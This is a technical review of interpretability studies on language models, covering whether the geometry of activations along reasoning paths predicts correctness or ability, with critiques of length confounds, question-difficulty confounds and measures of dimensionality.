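He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, also doubt that step numbers mark stages of reasoning, because step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. They grouped activations from different questions by step number and found a clear cluster only for step 1. The agreement between clusters and step numbers was 0.36 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When they instead grouped attempts at the same question by relative progress, agreement rose to 0.53. Part of the rise may come from keeping the question fixed, which removes a source of variation. The weak clusters are compatible with the accurate probes, because probes can read directions that barely affect the distances between activations.

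### Does the path reveal whether the answer is right?

Sun and colleagues next measured how far the final-layer activation moves between steps in the Instruct model. The table gives average distances for GSM8K.

| Move | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

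The first moves in activation space are practically the same for correct and wrong solutions, but the moves near the end are shorter for wrong ones. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a reasoning model, where activations changed more from token to token in correct runs, mainly near the end. In a comparison model without reasoning training, correct and wrong runs differed little.

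Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from the late steps to predict whether a solution was correct. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (chance is 0.5). The classifier's AUC averaged 0.83 across layers and reached 0.87 at layer 29, while classifiers based on the first steps averaged 0.61 to 0.63. The number of steps alone gave 0.65. The AUC hardly changed when the researchers resampled the data to give correct and wrong solutions similar lengths, so length does not explain this result.

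The final activation alone, taken just before the answer marker, averaged 0.81. Sun and colleagues suggest that the small advantage of the late-step features shows that correctness depends on the model's path as well as its endpoint. But the advantage disappears in their averages over three random seeds. At its best layer, the final activation alone scored 0.859 after compression with PCA, and adding the last move gave 0.853. The prediction is also made after the reasoning is complete, so it is closer to checking a finished solution than to forecasting its outcome midway.

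The classifier transferred much worse than the step probes. Its AUC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, to 0.64 on MMLU, and to 0.60 on GSM8K answers written without a prescribed format. The GSM8K answers address the same kind of question, so much of what the classifier learned must be specific to the format.

### Steering an attempt back on course

Sun and colleagues then tried to correct solutions that were going wrong. Their simplest method inserted text just before the answer. Adding "Wait, let me double check" to every solution lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points, because it disrupted many correct ones. They also tried inserting text only when the classifier predicted failure, which happened in about 12% of cases. The best insertion, a new step label, then raised accuracy by 0.9 points. It corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers that the classifier had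 flagged but spoiled 14 right ones.

In a second method, Sun and colleagues averaged the activations of correct solutions at each step to get an "ideal trajectory". Whenever a new attempt strayed too far from it, they moved the activation part of the way back. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems (13 more correct answers out of 171) and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems. It hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The researchers did not compare this with equally large moves in random directions, so it is unclear how much the ideal trajectory itself matters.

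The direction from ordinary steps towards the answer marker gave clearer control. Adding it just before the answer marker shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning. Moderate strengths changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, but higher strengths made the model repeat itself. The direction can therefore affect when the model stops reasoning, a more limited role than determining whether the reasoning is sound.

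### Longer paths are less direct

A path's directness is the straight-line distance between its ends divided by its total length. It is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for one that wanders. Directness also depends on the number of steps, so successful reasoning is not necessarily more direct.

The steps of a high-dimensional random walk are almost at right angles to each other, so after *N* steps of length 1 the walk ends about √*N* from where it started. Dividing this distance by the path length, *N*, gives a directness of about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400, although the walks differ only in length. If the points are unrelated to each other, the first and last are only about one step apart however long the path is, so directness is about 1/*N*, or 0.01 and 0.0025 for the same numbers of steps.

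Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, compared six reasoning-trained models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. They used 500 competitive programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models, and recorded the compared models' activations at every tenth token in five layers.

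On the programming problems, directness had a median rank correlation of −0.73 with difficulty in the reasoning-trained models, so harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a straight line predicting directness from the log of the number of tokens, then correlated difficulty with the residuals. The correlation became positive, as the corrected medians in the table show.

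| Problems | Reasoning-trained models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

After correction, the reasoning-trained models take more direct paths on harder programming problems, but the other models do not. In mathematics, the relationship reverses but is close to zero. On the satisfiability puzzles, both kinds of model have about the same positive correlation. The programming result appeared in the first tenth of the reasoning and held for correct and wrong attempts separately.

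The result depends on the correction for length. For example, if directness is exactly proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of tokens, chains of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens have relative directness of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The best straight line against log *N* predicts 0.90, 0.61, 0.33 and 0.04. The shortest and longest chains look more direct than the line predicts and the middle two less direct, although all four follow the same rule. Such errors could raise or lower the correlation with difficulty, depending on how the lengths are spread.

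Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections and report that a gap between the two kinds of model remained in the programming results, though its size varied. One gave nearly the same values as the main correction. Another fitted the logarithm of directness, which suits a rule like 1/√*N* or 1/*N*, and its values for the models were uncorrelated with those from the main correction (−0.003). The third matched problems of similar length, and its values were negatively correlated with those from the main correction (−0.62). The need to correct for length is therefore much better established than the claim that reasoning training makes paths more direct.

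The same problem affects other measures of shape. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, counted how many principal components explain 95% of the variance along a single attempt. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average was 155 for easy mathematics problems and 285 for hard ones, and the count distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.96. But *N* points span at most *N* − 1 dimensions, so a longer attempt can have a higher count. The difference remained when the researchers left out answers that hit the 1,200-token limit, though the remaining answers could still differ in length. When Gjølbye and colleagues corrected a similar measure for length, its correlation with difficulty on programming problems fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in reasoning-trained models.

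Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Scalars* that correct attempts move farther and bend less than wrong ones. They define movement as the distance between the path's two ends divided by the number of tokens, which again falls as 1/√*N* for a random walk. Longer attempts would therefore score lower even if nothing else differed. In R1-Distill, a classifier using movement and bending had an AUC of 0.81 on GSM8K and 0.75 on a set of harder mathematics problems. A plain linear probe did almost as well, at 0.80 and 0.75.

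*Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that hold a conversation and use tools over many turns. Failed episodes were longer because of retries and stalls, so the researchers took one activation per turn and compared successive moves between turns. The moves reversed direction somewhat more in failed episodes in all six combinations of task and model. The researchers then used these reversals and a measure of spread to decide when the model should reason for longer, which raised success on customer-service tasks from 24.1% to 39.6%. The geometry is therefore useful as a warning sign, whether or not the reversals cause the failures.

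### Easy questions look like good reasoning

Differences between questions can also make a predictor look better than it is. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 90% of attempts and a hard one in 10%. A predictor that gives every attempt at the easy question the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score has an AUC of 0.90, although it uses no information about the reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, its AUC is 0.5.

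He and colleagues tested for this by sampling 32 attempts at each question and training a linear predictor on activations from about 15% of the way through each attempt. They measured its AUC across different questions, and then between correct and wrong attempts at the same question. The table gives averages over four models.

| Benchmark | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
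| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of the apparent signal therefore came from the question. R1-Distill on GSM8K was an exception, with a drop of only 0.01. In another test, the researchers cut attempts short, added "The answer is" and let the model finish 128 times. When they cut an attempt near its start, the model almost never gave the right answer, yet a small neural network could already predict from the activations whether the full attempt would succeed. The network probably detects how solvable the question is, since the model has hardly begun to reason at that point.

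This also affects the early predictions of Masoomi and colleagues. They predicted whether an answer would be correct using features of the path over the first 20% of the attempt, such as its average position, spread and speed. Their dataset contained only 43 very easy and 43 very hard questions, with three attempts at each. The last column shows the AUC of a predictor given only the label "easy" or "hard", calculated from the success rates they report.

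| Model | Path features from the first 20% | Easy or hard label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The path features did worse than the label in the middle model and better in the other two. However, they include the first activation after the question, which could reveal finer differences in difficulty than the label does. The test questions were not in the training data, so the predictor could not have memorised them, but it could still have learned what hard questions look like. Answer length is less of a concern, because predictions from only the first 64 tokens of each answer were about as accurate.

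Correct and wrong attempts at the same question do seem to differ. He and colleagues trained new linear predictors only on pairs of correct and wrong attempts at one question, matched by relative progress. In the last phase of reasoning, these predictors had within-question AUCs between 0.61 and 0.94, depending on the model and benchmark. By then an attempt may already contain its answer, so the predictors could be detecting a wrong result rather than the faulty reasoning behind it.

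They also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the directions these predictors had learned. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6%. The reported percentages fit a test of 150 questions in which 12 wrong answers became right and 4 right answers became wrong. Steering only in the first of the five phases produced most of this gain. Steering in the last two changed nothing, although correct and wrong attempts are easiest to distinguish late in the reasoning. Late steering has little reasoning left to influence, so the phase where a probe best detects correctness can be a poor one in which to intervene. On the logic puzzles, steering corrected 58% of the wrong answers but made 18% of the right ones wrong, and accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

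### Finding the step that went wrong

Predicting that an attempt will fail is easier than finding where it fails. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They stopped each wrong attempt at many points and let the model continue 8 or 16 times from each point. They counted an attempt as lost from a given point if the success rate was at most 10% there and at every later point they tested.

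Failed attempts fell into three groups. In some, the problem was beyond the model from the start, some became unrecoverable at a particular step, and some could still have succeeded at every point tested. A probe trained on activations to predict whether the final answer was correct had an AUC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77, so the activations added little.

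The probe also missed many failures. In the larger model, it rated 81% of the failed attempts with a fatal step, and 47% of the failed attempts that stayed recoverable, as more likely right than wrong. Another probe, trained differently on the same activations, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. A probe's confidence therefore depends partly on how researchers trained it, so it would be a mistake to read it as the model's own assessment.

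The researchers tested whether probes could locate the fatal step better than a rule that always picks the same fraction of the way through an attempt. The rule is hard to beat because fatal steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through in the smaller model and 75% in the larger. They trained a probe on known fatal steps and tested it on 2,289 new attempts by the smaller model, counting a prediction as correct if it was within two steps. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. In the larger model, they tested only a probe trained on the success rates of the continuations, and it did worse than the rule every time.

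The activations may still contain this information. An average of five probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. The labels are noisy because they come from few continuations. For about half of the attempts, the activation recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the probes they tested.

A chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer can still contain activations that help the model answer correctly in a different run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes earlier patching experiments on GSM8K, in which researchers copied activations from a failed chain of thought into a run that had to answer the same question directly. Some of these activations led the model to the correct answer. A linear probe could distinguish them from the others on new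 questions.

### Do paths follow the logic of an argument?

The studies above compare attempts by their outcome. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that the shape of a path reflects the logical form of an argument. For example, "All dogs are mammals, Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal" and "All roses are plants, this is a rose, so this is a plant" have the same logic but different topics. Their paths should therefore lie in different parts of the activation space but bend in similar places. Zhou and colleagues make the same prediction for arguments translated into other languages.

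In their framework, each statement moves the activation by some vector. The topic mainly affects where the path is, while the logic controls the size and direction of the moves. A change of topic may shift or rotate the whole path, but shifting or rotating a path doesn't change its curvature, so they look for correlated curvature between arguments that share a logical structure.

Such a correlation could also come from wording. Arguments with the same logical structure often have words such as "all" and "so" in the same places, and their statements may have similar lengths. Translation changes the words but can preserve the order and function of the statements. To isolate the effect of logic, one would check whether the paths of valid and invalid arguments with nearly the same wording differ more than the paths of valid arguments about different topics.

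Later work has used the idea but disagrees about how much it explains. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) calls the analysis largely theoretical and notes that it focuses on idealised logical structures rather than the untidy text that models usually process. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) used the same measure to compare paths for problems needing 6 to 11 reasoning steps. Among four architectures, BERT had the most similar curvature across the different numbers of steps, which the paper attributes to a consistent internal rule for each logical step. However, if the longer problems repeat the sentence patterns of the shorter ones, a model could produce similar curves by responding to those patterns alone.

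## Can a model's abilities be read from the shape of its activations?

The classifiers in the previous section classified attempts the model had already started writing. It is harder to predict what a model can do before it is given the task. If developers could do this from the geometry of its activations, they could look for the model's weaknesses without writing and marking a question for every possible case.

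### Predicting failures from angles

The best evidence that a model's abilities can be read from the shape of its activations comes from *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied questions that combine two things a model knows. For example, a model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet fail to give the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers predicted such failures from the angle between the activations for the two parts, without using the model's activations on the combined question.

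They propose that the cause is interference from superposition. In theory the model can still recover a few active features exactly, but noise makes this harder when the directions are similar. Suppose two directions have length 1 and a cosine of *c*. The vector that reads the first without interference from the second has length 1/√(1 − *c*²) and multiplies any noise by the same factor. Noise barely grows at a cosine of 0.1, but grows by 25% at 0.6 and more than triples at 0.95.

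For *n* directions, a₁ to aₙ, the interference score is

CI = maxᵢ (1/*n*) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For each direction, the formula adds up the absolute cosines with the other directions. The score is the largest of these totals divided by *n*, the number of directions. With two directions, the score is half the absolute cosine, so cosines of 0.1 and 0.6 give scores of 0.05 and 0.3. With three directions whose pairwise cosines are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest total is 0.6 + 0.2, and the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

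For the *1984* question, Lu and colleagues asked each part separately and took the activation of its last token. For a fact in another language, they combined the activation for the English version of the question with a subspace fitted to ordinary text in that language. They also trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial set of commands such as "jump twice", and averaged the activations for each word in a command.

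The raw activations cluster by type of prompt, and these clusters can dominate the angles. The researchers therefore subtracted from each activation the average of its cluster. Without this step, higher scores in Llama-3.2-3B went with more correct answers, the opposite of the prediction. Clusters can cause such a reversal if they differ in both typical score and difficulty. For example, accuracy might fall from 20% to 10% as scores rise from 0.1 to 0.2 in one cluster, and from 60% to 50% as they rise from 0.3 to 0.4 in another. If the two clusters were pooled, higher scores would go with higher accuracy overall.

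Lu and colleagues ranked the combinations from highest score to lowest and measured how well the ranking picked out failures, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of real failures among the combinations flagged, averaged over different cut-offs. A random ranking scores the same as the failure rate, so an area of 0.8 is no better than chance for a model that fails 80% of the time. In the two tasks with real language models, they aimed to include only cases where the model could handle each part separately.

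| Task | Model | Failure rate | Area for the interference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN commands | 12 dimensions, trained on 4% of commands | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN commands | 64 dimensions, trained on 8% of commands | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
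| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking beat the failure rate in all ten languages. In two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 model-language combinations, 18 of them significantly. The exception was Chinese in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's extensive Chinese training data may let it recall these facts directly, without combining an English-centred fact with a language.

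For two-step questions in Llama-3.2-3B, the score had a correlation of −0.21 with correctness, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in individual answers. That is enough to assemble a harder test set, but not to predict a single answer with confidence. In OLMo and Qwen, the highest-ranked combinations were not quite the hardest. The researchers suggest that very similar directions may sometimes reinforce each other.

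Predictions for whole topics, such as national capitals, were less consistent. On held-out facts in Llama-3.2-3B, topics with higher scores had significantly lower accuracy in only five of the ten languages.

The method also needs some results from the combinations it is supposed to predict. Lu and colleagues chose which layer to measure by checking predictions on a tenth of the examples. Someone who had tested no combinations would not know which layer to measure.

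The angles may reflect something simpler, such as how common the concepts are. The researchers could check this in SCAN because they had all the training data. The relation generally held among commands of the same length. In 11 of 13 models, the score was also more strongly related to correctness than word frequency or co-occurrence was. The researchers didn't make this comparison for the larger language models, so rare names could still explain part of those results.

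Another SCAN experiment suggests that most of the signal is not specific to a model. Lu and colleagues took 75 models of the same size, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and predicted each model's failures from its own angles and from those of the other 74. If all 75 sets of angles predicted equally well, a model's own would rank 38th from the bottom on average. They ranked 42nd, significantly better than chance, but another model's angles usually worked about as well. Much of the signal probably comes from the task and data that the models share.

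### Skills that work alone and fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) reports a case where features of single skills did not predict which pairs would fail when combined. A skill here is a block of 20 learned vectors placed in the model's input, while the model's weights stay fixed. One skill moves the first digit of a string to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328.

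The researchers trained each skill separately, then put two blocks in the same prompt. Across seven combinations of task and model, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When they ran the model twice, using the first result as the second input, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%. The models could apply each skill but rarely combine the two in one run.

For Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers tried to predict which pairs of skills would interfere, using features that probes had extracted from each skill separately. None of the eight held-out tests was significant, with p-values from 0.12 to 0.88. The rank correlation over 24 pairs, −0.16, was not significant either.

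This is consistent with the angle results, because the experiments differ in both the concepts and the predictor. A language model learns authors and birth years during the same training run, so training has many chances to adapt the later layers to both. The skill blocks came from separate training runs, and none had been used with another newly learned block before the test. The predictor here was a set of features from probes instead of the interference score. Also, nearly every pair failed in these two models, with average accuracies of about 3% and 1% in one run, so there may have been too little variation to predict.

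The skill experiments found effects that the angle between two concepts cannot explain. One skill shifts digits to the right, and another replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0. The correct answer is the same whichever skill is applied first. Yet in the four digit models, average accuracy was between 0.3 and 3.3% when the shift came first, and between 11 and 44% when it came second. A cosine is the same in both orders, so it predicts no difference.

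Whether a skill works can also depend on the input's position. *When Skills Fail to Compose* describes a test with only one skill, in which the researchers shifted the input's position numbers by 20 without inserting anything. In 63 of 66 cases, a skill that had worked reliably then succeeded less than 20% of the time. Measuring the skill only in its usual position would not reveal this weakness.

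### Phases during training

Other studies look for signs of ability in the whole cloud of activations. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed its effective rank through training. Like the participation ratio, effective rank estimates how many directions the activations use. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance along principal component *i*, then

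effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.4, and three equal variances give 3. Li and colleagues computed the effective rank of the last-token activations from thousands of web texts, using saved copies of OLMo-2 and Pythia models from different points in training.

Effective rank first fell sharply, while the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold, as the predictions of the Pythia models increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Finally, effective rank fell again, and most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, came in this phase. The training loss (the model's prediction error) fell almost steadily throughout, so it did not show these phases.

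After pretraining, the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose during fine-tuning on example answers and again during training on pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model did better after reinforcement learning than before it when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the drop in effective rank is associated with a narrower range of solutions.

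These results do not establish that effective rank predicts ability better than loss or training time does. The same rank can occur once while the rank is rising and again while it is falling, when the model is more capable. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved both while the rank rose and while it fell. A stronger test would compare models with the same loss but different ranks and check whether rank predicts which model answers more questions correctly. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

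They also reproduced the phases in a simple linear model. The only conditions needed were that some tokens were much more common than others and that the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. The model learned to separate common tokens first, and its effective rank began to fall as it learned to separate the rare ones. The rise and fall in effective rank can therefore come from ordinary next-token training, without any sudden change in the model's abilities.

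### Larger models and legal reasoning

*The Geometry of Thought*, from January 2026, makes a similar claim about size. It compares Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four kinds of problem. Its main measure is the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance.

| Kind of problem | Problems in the sample | Components, 8 billion parameters | Components, 70 billion parameters |
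|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 |
| Programming | 164 | 115 | 92 |

The paper concludes that making a model larger causes its legal reasoning to "crystallise" into a simpler form but leaves its mathematical and scientific reasoning unchanged. However, the main measure uses only the activation of the last prompt token, before the model has written any reasoning, so it does not describe reasoning paths.

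Differences between the kinds of problem are also hard to interpret, because the 164 programming points can span at most 163 dimensions, however complex programming is. The value 501 appears in three of the eight conditions, and the ratio between this measure and its counterpart for single attempts is the same in all three. This suggests a limit in the calculation may have set the value. If so, the constant result for mathematics could hide a change, and the true size of the fall for law would be unknown.

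Another of the paper's measures does use the paths, by comparing the directions of the moves from first to last activation. On legal problems, these directions were more similar in the larger model, with an average cosine of 0.94 to their common direction, up from 0.72. Better legal reasoning could cause this, but so could more consistent formatting. The prompts asked for a fixed label before the answer, and responses that end in the same way probably have similar last activations.

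The cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 for every kind of problem and both model sizes, so it does not track ability. It is close to the −0.5 expected for unrelated points, and a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring activations would account for the difference.

The experiment closest to a test of prediction used a network to estimate the last activation of an attempt from the beginning of that attempt, and a trained decoder to read the model's answer from the estimate. On legal classification, the decoded answer matched the model's actual answer 63.6% of the time, about 10 percentage points above the baselines. The method predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The experiment also used the smaller model, in which legal reasoning had supposedly not yet crystallised, so it cannot show that crystallisation makes answers easier to predict.

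*The Geometry of Thought* uses the benchmarks to describe geometry rather than to score the models, and it compares only two model sizes, from different Llama releases. It therefore cannot show that geometry predicts ability better than parameter count does.

### One ability, many shapes

There is also a mathematical reason why a shape may not reveal an ability. Suppose the rest of a model reads an activation *h* only by multiplying it by a matrix of weights *W*. For any invertible matrix *A*,

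*Wh* = (*WA*⁻¹)(*Ah*)

If a model reads an activation *h* with a matrix *W*, a second model could hold *Ah* instead, where *A* is an invertible matrix, read it with *WA*⁻¹, and give the same output for every input. In the first section, doubling the third coordinate of a = (1, 2, 2) and c = (2, 1, −2) nearly doubled the distance between them. A readout that adds the first and third coordinates gives 3 for a and 0 for c before the stretch, and halving its weight on the third coordinate gives the same values afterward.

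*A* can do more than stretch one coordinate. A thousand activations in 4,096 dimensions will usually be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are, *A* can move them to any other thousand linearly independent positions. For example, it could turn tight clusters into points that are all equally far apart, without changing any output.

Normalisation layers restrict this freedom in the residual stream, because they rescale each vector by its length before the model uses it. A stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, so normalisation then rescales them differently, and a fixed change to the readout cannot generally correct for this. Rotating the model's weights can still compensate for a rotation of the activations, but a rotation leaves their shape unchanged.

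The freedom remains where one matrix feeds directly into another. For instance, an attention head computes a "value" vector for each token, takes a weighted average of these vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix. Stretching the value vectors and making the opposite change to the output matrix leaves the head's output exactly the same. Distances between value vectors are therefore much less informative than distances in the residual stream.

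Stretching the coordinates also changes cosines, which affects how to interpret the interference score. Lu and colleagues measure angles in the residual stream, where normalisation makes them less arbitrary. But their explanation also requires the model's readouts to be imperfect, because a model with ideal readouts and no noise could combine overlapping concepts without error.

### Large features and important features

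Some features affect the shape of a model's activations much more than others that the model computes equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. Simpler features and those learned earlier tended to account for more of the variance in the activations, even when the networks computed all the features equally well.

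PCA and CKA give the most weight to directions with high variance, so two models that share a simple feature can look alike even if only one of them has also learned a complex one.

Li and colleagues found that high-variance directions can also matter surprisingly little in language models. They measured accuracy on SciQ after removing the ten directions of greatest variance, and again after keeping only those ten.

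| Model | Unchanged | Top ten directions removed | Only the top ten kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% |

With the top 50 directions, accuracy was only 31 to 33% in all six models tested, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. A plot of the first two components would therefore leave out nearly everything these models needed to answer the questions.

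### Same behaviour, different internals

Networks can also produce the same outputs by different internal means. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks far simpler than language models, each of which draws a single picture by computing a colour for every position. Some came from an evolutionary process in which people chose the pictures they liked, and others learned to draw the same pictures through ordinary training. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. Similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the picture.

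In related work on separately learned skills, researchers trained skills alongside fixed partner blocks in two Qwen models until median accuracy on the pairs reached 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced each partner with a different block that performed the same operation. Each replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. So two blocks can show the same ability alone but differ greatly in how well they work with other blocks.

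### Checking behaviour first

The geometry of a model's activations on a task is easy to misread if the model cannot do the task. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, one version of a skill for taking remainders after division by three was correct on 3% of inputs when tested alone. It affected nine of the 27 pairs in its set. Someone who tested only the pairs might have looked for interference between two skills when one of them was missing. Leaving out the set with the failed skill raised average accuracy over two runs from 88.2% to 98.1%.

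A model's activations can form a tidy shape even when the model is poor at the related task. GPT-2 has a circle of months but can hardly do month arithmetic, and the path of activations along a text can straighten without the model's answers improving. *The Geometry of Thought* cut off each response at 512 tokens, so the last activation of a long response may come from the middle of its reasoning. If the larger model finished more often, that alone would make its paths look different. Measuring how often each model finished, and how often it was right, would help to separate the effect of the cutoff from a difference in ability.

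A defender of interpretability can reply that behavioural tests are also an incomplete guide to a model's abilities, since two models with equal scores may fail on different questions outside the test. A correct account of how a model solves a task could identify inputs on which it will fail, so rigorous interpretation could itself be a form of evaluation. Lu and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should check their theories by predicting a model's failures on new inputs, without altering the model.

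Some of the work in earlier sections supports this reply. Researchers used the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to find text that disrupts its line breaks. The account of month arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B separated failures to add from failures to convert the sum to a month, which an accuracy score does not distinguish.

To read a model's abilities from the shape of its activations, researchers need to know how well the model does the task, and they should intervene to show that it uses the proposed features. They should also fix their prediction before testing it on new inputs, and show that it beats simpler predictions from question length, word frequency or earlier scores. The interference score meets some of these conditions, since it predicts failures on held-out combinations and usually beats simple word statistics in SCAN. But Lu and colleagues did not move the directions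 of two concepts apart to see whether the model then combined them correctly. The overlap may cause the failures, or both may result from something else, such as too few training examples of the concepts together.
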